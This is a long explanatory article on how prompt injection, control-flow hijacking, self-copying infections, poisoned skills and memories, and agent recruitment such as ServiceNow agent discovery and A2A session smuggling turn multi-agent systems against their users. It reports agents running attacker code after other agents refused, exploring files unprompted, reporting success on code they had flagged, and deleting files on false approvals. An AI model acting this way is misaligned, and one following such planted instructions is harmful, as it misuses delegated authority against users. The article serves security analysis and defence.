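# Goal hijacking and identity abuse in multi-agent LLM systems: how agents inherit and lose delegated authority

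## Acting on another's behalf: agents, principals and the confused deputy

Goal hijacking and identity abuse are two security failures of AI agents, which are language models that plan and take actions through software tools on someone's behalf. In goal hijacking, an outside party gets an agent to pursue that party's goal instead of the user's, while the agent keeps the access the user gave it. In identity abuse, someone uses an agent's identity, or the authority lent to it, without being entitled to. Both failures become harder to contain when several agents share a task, because an agent that passes on work may also pass on the credentials the work requires. Computer security researchers have called the underlying problem the "confused deputy" problem since the 1980s. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for a party who lacks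 it.

### Agents, sub-agents and tools

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, uses "agent" only for a system that runs a loop in which the model plans a step, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input.

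A tool is any function that the harness can run at the model's request, such as a database query, a file operation or a call to a payment service. The model receives a description of each tool and writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, which the harness executes. Many tools connect to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers messages between agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of those tools change something in the outside world.

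For larger tasks, one agent, the orchestrator, often directs others. It splits the task and decides which agent acts next, and each sub-agent carries out its part. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of this kind of delegation, describes how coding products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor do this. The main agent has a tool for launching sub-agents and can run several at once. Each sub-agent has its own prompt, a short list of permitted tools and a separate context window (the text a model can consider at one time), and returns its results to the main agent.

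Agents delegate to one another mostly in ordinary language. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, calls the interface between orchestrator and sub-agent "fundamentally a prompt". *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that writes machine-checked mathematics. Sub-agents in this system cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and work only from the instructions, notes and files that the orchestrator assigns to them. The system also gives parallel sub-agents separate sets of files to edit, but no software enforces the division. Such a limit lasts only as long as each agent passes it on and the next one follows it.

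Organisations still rarely connect agents to one another by design, according to Reid and colleagues' consultations with companies in mid-2026. Coding tools are the main exception. Some customer-service systems do route a query from one agent to a specialist, but they usually pass on the whole original context, so restrictions are unlikely to be lost. Restrictions are more likely to be lost when an orchestrator writes a new summary of the task for each sub-agent.

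### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

The person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts is its principal. From the principal, authority passes along a delegation chain: to the agent, to any sub-agents, and finally to the tools. Surapani and colleagues divide the chain into five layers:

- the human user, whose request starts the work and is the source of legitimate authority
- the operator, which configures the agent, sets policy and supplies credentials
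- the orchestrator
- the sub-agents
- the tool endpoints, meaning the services and databases that carry out the final operation

They call all five layers "principals" because each has an identity or obligations that matter to the final action. A user may ask for something that the operator's policy forbids, and an operator may give an agent tools that a particular user has no right to use.

The service at the end of the chain must authenticate the caller, which means establishing who it is, and authorize the request, which means deciding whether that caller may perform this operation for this person and this task. A credential helps with both because it identifies its holder and carries a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits. (Some credentials, known as bearer tokens, work for whoever holds them.) In a sound chain, the scope narrows each time authority passes to another agent,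 a practice known as attenuation. But a valid credential from a known agent fully establishes only who is calling. The agent may be allowed to use the payment service in general but not to make the payment it has just requested.

Surapani and colleagues treat a model's choice to call a tool as a proposal that software at an enforcement point outside the model must allow or refuse. The choice itself is neither authentication nor authorization. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, separates two controls that developers often treat as one. The first determines which tools an agent has, such as a tool for issuing refunds. The second determines whether the agent may send a specific refund amount to a specific account. Checking the format of the request can't replace the second control, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as a customer's.

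### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They placed instructions in material that an application would later retrieve, and showed that this worked against Bing's GPT-4 chat and against code-completion engines, with no direct access to either. Most earlier work on prompt attacks had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The method works because nothing in a model's architecture separates commands from material to work on. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that software joins the user's request, web pages, emails and tool results into a single sequence of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and that the same layers process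 all of it. Training can make a model more likely to favour the user's instructions, but it does not create that separation.

The security foundation OWASP ranks prompt injection first among attacks on language-model applications. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever treating the input as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent way to separate data from instructions, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody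 will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success, which requires the model to follow the planted instruction instead of the user's task. Not every instruction in a document is an attack. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to follow the instruction about oven temperature.

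### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy, a systems architect, introduced the confused deputy to the literature in a three-page 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. It tells what Hardy calls "a nearly true story", which took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler stored in a system directory, SYSX, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file in SYSX named STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL.

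One customer learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

No component malfunctioned, and Hardy shows that the obvious repairs are awkward. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. Banning output to SYSX would block people with legitimate access to it, and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Banning output to BILL would leave every other sensitive file exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when the compiler received its licence.

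The problem, he argues, is that the compiler "serves two masters". It drew some authority from the customer who ran it and some from the licence, and it could not specify which of the two it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them. The compiler could then ask to open BILL on the customer's authority alone, and the request would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and some authority concerned things other than files.

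Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for STAT, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to BILL could not supply a capability for it, and typing the file's name would have no effect.

### Two kinds of confused deputy

Hardy's story translates easily into a formal definition. In *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a confused deputy requires a user who lacks some privilege, a deputy who has it, and a request from the user that leads the deputy to exercise it. Siu and colleagues adapt the condition to language-model agents. Let *R* be the set of permissions, so that a pair such as (user, calendar) belongs to *R* if the user may access the calendar. An agent that accesses some target is then a confused deputy when

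(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*,

where "user" means the authenticated person who started the task. In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee may not open the personnel database. The agent may, because it performs administrative work there, and it answers the request. The remedy follows from the condition: the agent should have acted with the employee's permissions and left its own aside.

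Other security researchers use "confused deputy" for a different situation. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines it as an agent with legitimate authority that injected content turns to the attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The attacker has no account and gives the agent no command, but writes a web page or an email that an agent working for someone else reads. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data in this way, distinguishes the two situations by what is unclear to the deputy. Hardy's compiler could not tell apart the parties it served, while an agent that reads planted text serves one party throughout but misunderstands what that party intended.

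The salary case is user-driven and the planted email is content-driven, but the formal condition covers only user-driven cases. Suppose a finance manager who is authorized to make payments runs the agent, and a stranger's email leads the agent to send the stranger money. The pair (user, target) belongs to *R*, so the first half of the condition is false and the formula does not classify the agent as a confused deputy. The formula has no term for the email's author. Restricting the agent to the manager's own permissions doesn't help either, because those permissions allow the payment. Tymshare's system call would also have failed to help if the customer had been allowed to overwrite BILL.

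Siu and colleagues do not overlook this kind of attack; they place it under indirect prompt injection, for which they give a separate condition. Take the inputs that served as instructions for an action. An injection has occurred if at least one of them comes from a source *s* outside the set *S* of authenticated sources, and the action does not serve the user's objective:

*s* ∉ *S* and *H*(action, history, objective) = 0.

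The function *H* returns 1 when an action contributes to the objective, given what the agent has done so far, and 0 otherwise. It returns 1 for the oven temperature and 0 for the stranger's payment. Siu and colleagues present both *H* and the tracing of an action to the inputs that caused it as ideal functions that real systems can only approximate.

The condition itself also has a gap, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains a line naming a particular payment card. Paying by that card serves the order, so *H* is 1 and the condition for injection does not hold. The paper still calls the case a violation because a web page should not choose the card, but its combined definition of a secure action excuses an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the objective. An attacker who can make the unwanted act look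 like part of the task would benefit from the same exemption.

The broader wording in *Proof-of-Continuity* can cover both kinds of deputy if "user" means anyone whose text causes the act. The stranger lacks the right to pay, the agent has it, and the email serves as the request. David C takes a design rule based on the same idea from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an agent that has opened a stranger's email could not make any payment. The rule is hard to follow because much of an agent's value lies in reading what outsiders send and acting on it. David C adds that designers can repair a classical confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only limit the damage.

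### The invoice and the payment

Surapani and colleagues trace a content-driven confused deputy through a small chain of agents in six steps. A user wants a summary of the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message in the inbox contains a payment request, and a finance sub-agent makes the payment.

| Step | What happens | Goal the agents pursue | Read-only limit |
|---|---|---|---|
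| 1 | The user authorizes the orchestrator to summarize the invoices | Summary | In force |
| 2 | The orchestrator reads a message that contains an outsider's text | Summary | In force |
| 3 | The text asks for a payment | Summary | In force |
| 4 | The orchestrator passes the request to the finance sub-agent without the read-only limit | **Payment: the goal changes here** | **Lost here** |
| 5 | The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment | Payment | Absent |
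| 6 | The payment service authenticates the caller but cannot tell that an email prompted the payment | Payment | Absent |

Nothing has gone wrong by the end of step 3. The inbox contains an injection, as any inbox open to the public may, and an orchestrator that only listed the message among the others would have done its job. In the hand-off at step 4, the orchestrator treats a sentence in an email as work to assign, which is the goal hijacking. It also leaves out the restriction that came with the original task. This makes identity abuse possible, because a credential issued for the organisation's own payments is now used on behalf of an outsider.

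The payment required both of these separate faults. If the orchestrator had adopted the outsider's request but passed on the read-only limit in a form that the payment tool enforced, the tool would have refused the sub-agent's attempt to pay. If the limit had been lost when no message contained a payment request, the sub-agent would have held more authority than its work required, but probably nobody would have noticed.

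The payment can go through even if the orchestrator never holds the right to pay, as long as the finance sub-agent has a payment credential for its ordinary work and accepts tasks from the orchestrator. If the sub-agent runs in isolation, as in the systems described above, it sees an instruction to pay from the agent that normally instructs it, but not the user's request for a summary or the email. The payment service has even less information, because it receives only a genuine credential and a well-formed request.

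Whether the formal condition for a confused deputy applies here depends on whether the user is allowed to make payments, which plays no part in the attack. The condition is false if the user is the finance manager, who is allowed to make them, and true if the user is a clerk who is not. But in the clerk's case, the clerk counts as the person who commanded the payment, despite having asked only for a summary.

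## How outside content takes over a chain of agents

In the invoice example, the trouble began when the orchestrator turned a sentence from an email into work for another agent. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, named such attacks control-flow hijacking and measured how often they succeed. Control flow is the order in which the parts of a program run. In a multi-agent system, it is the order in which agents act, which an orchestrator usually decides as the work proceeds, based on what the agents report back.

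### Status reports as a way in

Agents pass each other data and metadata. Data is the substance of the work, such as the text of a web page or a finished summary. Triedman and colleagues use "metadata" to mean information about how the work is going, such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. The orchestrator relies on metadata to choose the next agent. If one agent reports that a file is missing, the orchestrator may send another to look for it. The system needs to adapt in this way to get past obstacles, but this also gives anyone who can influence a report some control over which agent acts next.

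An attacker can gain that influence without controlling any agent. The simplest version of the attack takes five steps:

1. The user asks the system to show the contents of a file, such as a saved email attachment.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to a file-reading agent.
3. The file opens with a false error message, according to which nobody can view the file without first running it as a program. Malicious code follows.
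4. The file-reading agent passes this text back as the result of its attempt.
5. The orchestrator takes the message for a real obstacle and tells a code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

The file-reading agent has accurately reported what it found. But the orchestrator cannot reliably tell whether the error came from the operating system or from the file, because either would arrive as text from the same trusted agent. Triedman and colleagues call the sub-agent a confused deputy that in effect launders the attacker's request.

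Their formal definition uses the action trace, which lists every action the agents take in a run and the output that led from each action to the next. An input hijacks the control flow if, after an agent processes it, the rest of the trace consists of actions the attacker specified, in code or in ordinary language. Because the definition applies to the sequence as a whole, an attack can meet it even if no single agent does anything unusual. Read literally, it excludes an attack that causes one harmful act and then lets the system finish the user's task. The experiments used a looser test, counting an attack as successful whenever the code-running agent reached the point of running the attacker's code.

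### The 2025 experiments

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. For AutoGen they tried three ways of choosing the next agent. Magentic-One has an orchestrator with a written task ledger, Selector has an orchestrator without one, and Round Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the Gemini models did not work with CrewAI.

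In the main test, a web page led the system to download a malicious file and open it. The test used three formats of false error and two wordings of the user's request, with 10 trials of each combination, for a total of 60 runs per pairing of orchestrator and model.

| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average as printed | Mean of the cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
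| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% | 67% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% | 70% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% | 77% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% | 49% |

The paper's headline figure for the web attack, an average success rate of 45–64%, comes from five printed averages, four of which do not equal the mean of their row. The three for AutoGen match the rows of a different experiment, in which the malicious file was already on the user's computer. The averages printed for that experiment match the AutoGen rows above, so the paper has probably swapped the two sets. A swap would not explain the smaller gap for MetaGPT. The averages calculated from the individual cells range from 49% to 77%, so the headline figure probably understates the attack's success rate.

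Other versions of the attack worked less often. Attacks on AutoGen succeeded 19–22% of the time on average when the false error and the code were on a single web page, and 27–36% when the page's text was shown only as a screenshot. Attempts to make CrewAI collect personal data and send it to the attacker succeeded in 3–65% of runs, depending on the models and whether the text came from a file or a web page.

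For comparison, the team tried three injection templates from earlier research, which succeeded in 0–1% of runs. They also asked the systems outright to run malicious code. GPT-4o mini refused 86% of these direct requests and complied with 6%, yet under AutoGen the same model ran the attacker's code in 88–100% of the web attacks. Its refusals depended heavily on whether the request was openly malicious or looked like a necessary step in opening a file.

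Triedman and colleagues conclude that control-flow hijacking is a different attack from indirect prompt injection. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, because a false error message planted in a file is also indirect prompt injection as Greshake and colleagues define it. The 0–1% result shows that three older wordings failed against these systems where an instruction presented as an operating error could succeed, but not that planted instructions in general fail against multi-agent systems.

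Developers have since replaced all four models, so the percentages describe a past generation and can't serve as estimates for current products.

### Refusals that did not stop the system

In several runs, an agent refused to do something harmful and the system did it anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a warning not to execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. In a CrewAI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to find a safe way to read it. It tested its method on a dummy file, noticed that this was not the file the user wanted, returned to the original file and ran the attacker's code.

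Sometimes one agent's warning did not reach the agent that needed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and said so in comments inside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the code to be run. One AutoGen system described a harmless file as asked, then, unprompted, explored the rest of the folder, found one of the experiment's attack files and executed it.

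Triedman and colleagues do not count how often such runs occurred, so they show only that this can happen. The mechanism is the same as in the main attack. An orchestrator can treat a refusal like any other failed step and try another way to complete the task. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests when tested alone may therefore give much less protection in a group of agents.

### When another agent contradicts the report

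*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an orchestrator catches a false report from one sub-agent when the others can contradict it. The tests use newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each of the 1,890 tasks has an orchestrator and four sub-agents. One sub-agent receives a risky goal, for example through poisoned instructions or an injected web page, while the other three keep working for the user. The team ran 16 combinations of eight orchestrator models and three harnesses.

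When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 combinations. Such cases are a small part of the data, with the risky agent keeping its influence after a contradiction in 760 of the benchmark's 27,826 valid runs. More often, the useful evidence played no part in the decision. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response decided the outcome in only 25.0% of tasks, though one was available in 84.0%.

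Following the risky response did not always end in damage. Under the OpenCode harness, Kimi K3 acted on contradicted responses in 92.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.6%, yet Kimi K3 had the lowest score for final harm of all 16 combinations. MiniMax-M3's rate was 77.7% under OpenCode but 48.0% under OpenClaw, because harnesses differ in which responses they return to the orchestrator and when. The experiment gives the risky goal to a sub-agent from the start, so its figures describe what happens after one agent has gone wrong, not how often an outsider could cause that.

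### Instructions that copy themselves

A false report works best when the orchestrator sees all of it. In a chain where each agent reads only the previous agent's output, a planted instruction can disappear as soon as one agent leaves it out of a summary. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that an attacker can prevent this by including an instruction for each agent to repeat the planted text in full for the next one. Agents with different tools can then carry out different parts of the attack, with one retrieving private records and adding them to the message, and another sending them out.

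The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When every agent could read the whole conversation, self-copying text worked better than a plain instruction in most cases. The exception was data theft in longer chains, where the plain instruction did better by an average of 8.48%, probably because copying gave each agent one more thing to get right. When agents saw only part of the history, the plain instruction rarely got past the second agent, while self-copying text continued down the chain with a success rate about 20% lower than with shared history.

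Later attacks of this type also survive a restart. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes one that begins with a single message, rewrites the victim agent's core configuration and then spreads to each new agent it encounters. The experiments used a controlled testbed with five models. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the idea to attacks that spread between different agent frameworks through stored files. For an attacker, stored text has an advantage over a message because an agent may read it much later, when nothing connects it with its source.

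### A false approval in the agent's own notes

Skills are reusable packages of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work, often from public repositories. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used skills to carry an attack from one stage of a task to the next. In their example, a user asks for a summary of some files and wants the originals kept. One skill has the agent record in a progress note that the summary is complete, which is true, and that a source file is approved for deletion, which is false. A later skill tells the agent to act on the note, so the agent deletes the file because of a false approval it wrote itself.

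The team counted an attack as successful only if the harmful act happened to the chosen target. In this example, neither marking the file for deletion nor deleting a different file would count. Across six models and four kinds of act (sending files out, running an outside script, deleting a file, and falsifying the output), the chains succeeded in 512 of 690 attempts, or 74.2%.

On GPT-5.4, the full chain succeeded in 84.3% of attempts, compared with 17.4% when all the instructions were merged into one skill and 3.5% when the harmful goal was stated openly. Changing the note to record the act as unauthorised reduced success to 27.0%, so the agent still sometimes acted against its own note. These figures cannot isolate the effect of the false approval because the comparisons changed more than one thing at a time. Merging the skills, for example, also removed the written note.

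The user would often have had little reason to suspect an attack. In attacks on GPT-5.4, the share of checks passed on the user's original task differed from normal by only 2.6 percentage points on average. That average includes failed attacks, so some successful ones may still have disrupted the task.

Dong and colleagues also prove that a note of this kind cannot settle whether an act is permitted. Suppose an agent decides from the note and its immediate context alone. Let *P*₊ be the distribution of what it sees when the user's request permits the act, and *P*₋ the distribution when the request forbids it. For any decision rule *f*, let FA(*f*) be the probability of allowing a forbidden act and FD(*f*) the probability of refusing a permitted one. Then

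FA(*f*) + FD(*f*) ≥ 1 − TV(*P*₊, *P*₋).

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The summary and the attacker's claim of approval read the same whether or not the user allowed deletion, so TV is 0 and the two error rates add up to 1. An agent that never deletes a file wrongly must therefore refuse every deletion the user wanted. Copying the note, or checking that nobody has altered it, adds no information about what the user permitted.

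The original request supplies that information, and the agent in these experiments could refer back to it. When the team prompted GPT-5.4 to check such files against the request, the attack success rate fell from 84.3% to 59.1%. But when there was no attack, the share of task checks passed also fell, from 86.7% to 56.3%. A sub-agent that never receives the user's request cannot compare files against it.

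### A false preference in memory

Many assistants keep a memory of facts about the user between conversations. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) study planted text that makes an assistant store a false memory about the user, an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. For example, a document might lead the assistant to remember that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The document is gone by the next conversation, but the memory remains and looks like the user's own preference.

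The attack works only if the assistant stores the false memory, the system retrieves it in a later conversation, and the assistant acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately on six models. Retrieval depended mostly on the subject of the later conversation. In tasks where the assistant used tools, a separate memory manager retrieved the false memory 94–98% of the time when the task was related to it and 13–18% when it was not. Once retrieved, the memory influenced 60–89% of the related tasks.

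The models differed far more at the first stage. When they controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored planted false memories about the user's preferences or beliefs in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When the planted text concerned actions the assistant should take, the rates fell to 91.5% and 6.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often refused such requests explicitly, while other models that did not store the memory usually ignored the text.

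The team also tried attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants, and ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The team had picked attacks that had already worked in the experiments, so these figures are consistent with Claude's lower rates. They confirm that the attack works on real products but don't measure how often it would succeed.

### How much the choice of model matters

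In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) conclude that vulnerability depends on how the agents are connected. This is nearly the opposite of what the evidence on agent memory suggests, which is that choosing a different model can prevent most attacks of some kinds. They built a pipeline of ten agents and ran it with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn. Text injected through retrieved content succeeded in 61–72% of runs, depending on the model. Three other attacks, which placed false plans, false reviews or substitute agents inside the pipeline, succeeded in 76–86%. Because the type of attack made more difference than the model, they recommend checking the messages between agents over switching to safer models.

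The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears because each type of attack had its own test of success. Injected text had to pass through at least two agents without any of them flagging it, while an attack on the plan succeeded if the agents followed less than half of the original plan. A difference between 70% and 80% may therefore reflect the tests as much as the attacks. The paper's numbers also conflict in places. It gives the largest difference between models as 7 percentage points, but its range for injected text spans 11 points. It calls injected text the most effective attack, although that attack has the lowest success rates. Its total of 1,080 attack runs matches 30 tasks, not the 20 it states.

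Bappy and colleagues also argue formally that replacing the model would not change an attack's probability of success. They express this as the probability that a message between agents violates a check the pipeline should have made, in a formula that contains no symbol for the model. But models write most of the messages, so the choice of model affects how often a message violates the check. The results support the narrower claim that all three models were highly vulnerable in a pipeline without such checks. Once injected text had succeeded, the pipeline recovered the correct answer less than 10% of the time with any of them.

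In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences when they tested a single agent that chose among MCP tools. They created hostile tools with attractive names and descriptions that returned instructions disguised as system messages. GPT-5 called these tools in 65–76% of tasks, but it never completed the planned credential theft or configuration file change, and the attack made it fail the user's task in only 22.0% of cases. Counting every call to a hostile tool as a successful attack would have made GPT-5 look about as vulnerable as the other models.

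Part of the difference comes from how the team developed the attack. They repeatedly revised the tools after studying failed attempts on one model, GLM-4.6, and then used them unchanged on the other four. Credential theft succeeded in 65.9% of tasks on GLM-4.6, in 11–35% on Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, and in none on GPT-5. The attack wasn't tuned to those three models either, so the lack of tuning does not explain all of GPT-5's resistance. An attacker who tuned the tools against GPT-5 might still do better.

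The table sets out what each study counted and how far its models differed.

| Study | What counts as success | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bappy and colleagues, injected text | The text passes at least two agents without a flag | 61% | 72% |
| Mao and colleagues, OpenCode harness | The orchestrator acts on a response that another agent contradicted | 49% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% (Kimi K2.6) |
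| Pulipaka and colleagues, memories about actions | The assistant stores the false memory | 7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 97% (GPT-5.4) |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, all three stages, related tasks | The assistant stores the memory, the system retrieves it and the assistant acts on it | 3% | 66% |
| Li and colleagues, credential theft | The agent hands over the credential | 0% (GPT-5) | 66% (GLM-4.6) |
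| Dong and colleagues, four acts combined | The act happens to the chosen target | 59% (Grok 4.5) | 84% (GPT-5.4) |

Models differed least where an attack only needed agents to pass text along, which is ordinary work that a model has little reason to refuse. They differed more where a model had to do something it might recognise as wrong, such as handing over a credential or storing a stranger's instruction as the user's wish. This also explains why the models in *Hidden in Memory* differed so much at the first of three stages, storing the memory. The assistant itself decided whether to store it, whereas a separate program handled retrieval.

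The skill chains fit this pattern less well. They ended in plainly harmful acts, yet every model carried them out more than half the time, probably because the false approval made the act look like part of the task and left the models less to recognise as harmful. Success rates varied more by model than by type of act, where they ranged only from 70% to 79%. Both differences are much smaller than the gap of 81 percentage points on GPT-5.4 between using the full chain and stating the same goal openly.

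The software around a model also affects these rates, as the MiniMax-M3 results under two harnesses showed. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran models in set-ups designed for other companies' assistants, which present documents and memory tools differently. GPT-5.5 stored false memories far less often in the set-ups designed for Claude and Gemini than in its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 remained comparatively resistant to false memories about actions even in more permissive set-ups, which the team thinks may result from its safety training.

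## How one agent recruits or deceives another

The false reports and approvals described so far mostly reached agents through files, web pages and stored notes. They can also come from other agents, either honest ones that pass on a bad request or hostile ones that an outsider operates.

### A ticket that called in a second agent

ServiceNow sells software for running help desks and other internal company services, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents to that software. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software, described how a Now Assist agent with modest abilities could recruit a more powerful one to carry out an attacker's request. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, had found the behaviour earlier that year.

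Now Assist agents can work together even if no developer has placed them in the same workflow. This feature, agent discovery, depends on three conditions, and all three hold by default:

- The underlying language model supports discovery. At the time, customers could choose ServiceNow's own model or one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- The agents belong to the same team. The platform groups agents into one team automatically when a customer deploys them to the same chat channel.
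- Each agent has "discoverable" status, which the platform assigns when a customer publishes the agent.

Two background components then connect the agents. The ReAct Engine manages the flow of information and assigns tasks. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches the team for the most suitable discoverable one. In the systems described earlier, a single orchestrator does both jobs.

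For his test, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read help-desk tickets and categorised them. The other could read, create and update records. He also created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. The attack had five steps:

1. The low-privileged user filed a ticket with instructions in its description field. They made it a condition of finishing the job that the agent copy the text of a protected ticket into this one, with help from other agents if necessary.
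2. The administrator asked the categorising agent to process the new ticket.
3. The agent read the description and treated the copying as part of its task. Discovery brought in the record-management agent, which had the tools for it.
4. The second agent read the protected ticket and wrote its content into the attacker's ticket.
5. The low-privileged user opened their own ticket and read the protected content.

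ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

The agents did all this with the administrator's privileges. By default, a Now Assist agent has the rights of the person who started the interaction, even if someone else wrote the text it reads. The remedy in the salary example, limiting an agent to the user's permissions, did not help here because the user was an administrator. The access rules that kept the attacker out of the protected ticket did not stop the agents, because the system treated every read and write as the administrator's. David C recommends a stricter rule, under which an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, and this would have blocked the copying.

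ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. It has since updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly, as The Hacker News reported. Costello agreed that this was "expected behavior" under certain default options and not a bug in the AI. But the three defaults are not enough for the attack to work. AppOmni notes that it succeeds only when the agents' tools run without a person approving each action. Its recommendations start there:

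- Run tools that change records or send email in supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action first.
- Leave off the setting that makes all of an agent's tools run autonomously if any one of them does. ServiceNow ships it switched off.
- Put agents with different duties in separate teams, so that a harmless agent cannot call on a powerful one.
- Monitor agents for actions that depart from the original task.

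Putting agents in separate teams limits the damage from a hijacking but does not prevent it, because an attacker can still use whatever tools the hijacked agent's own team has. The article's advice on monitoring leads to AgentGuard, a product that AppOmni sells and promotes throughout the piece. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about Costello's claim that organisations that have not examined their settings closely are "likely already at risk", because AppOmni gives no success rate and reports no affected customer. It casts little doubt on the mechanism, which ServiceNow accepted as intended behaviour. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident. The same research led to the discovery of a separate flaw, BodySnatcher. ServiceNow patched it and, according to CyberScoop, has no evidence that anyone exploited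 it before the fix.

### Extra turns in an open session

One company ran both Now Assist agents, and neither was hostile. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack that is possible when an outsider operates one of the agents. In this attack, which Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling, a malicious agent adds turns to a conversation that another agent has opened with it.

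The attack relies on stateful sessions, a useful feature of the A2A standard that lets both agents keep track of earlier messages and complete a task over several exchanges. A client agent sends an ordinary request to a remote agent. Before answering, the remote agent sends messages of its own, which the client handles as part of the same task. The remote agent then returns the answer the client asked for. Because a model writes the extra messages, the remote agent can adapt each one to the client's last reply, which a planted document cannot do.

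Unit 42 demonstrated this with a financial assistant as the client and a research assistant as the malicious remote agent. The financial assistant could view a user's portfolio and profile, and buy and sell shares. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the research assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the Japanese edition of Unit 42's report.

In the first demonstration, the user asked for a briefing on AI market news, and the financial assistant delegated the request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually disclosing its system instructions, its tools and how to call them, and the user's whole chat history. Its log has 17 entries between the request for news and the final answer.

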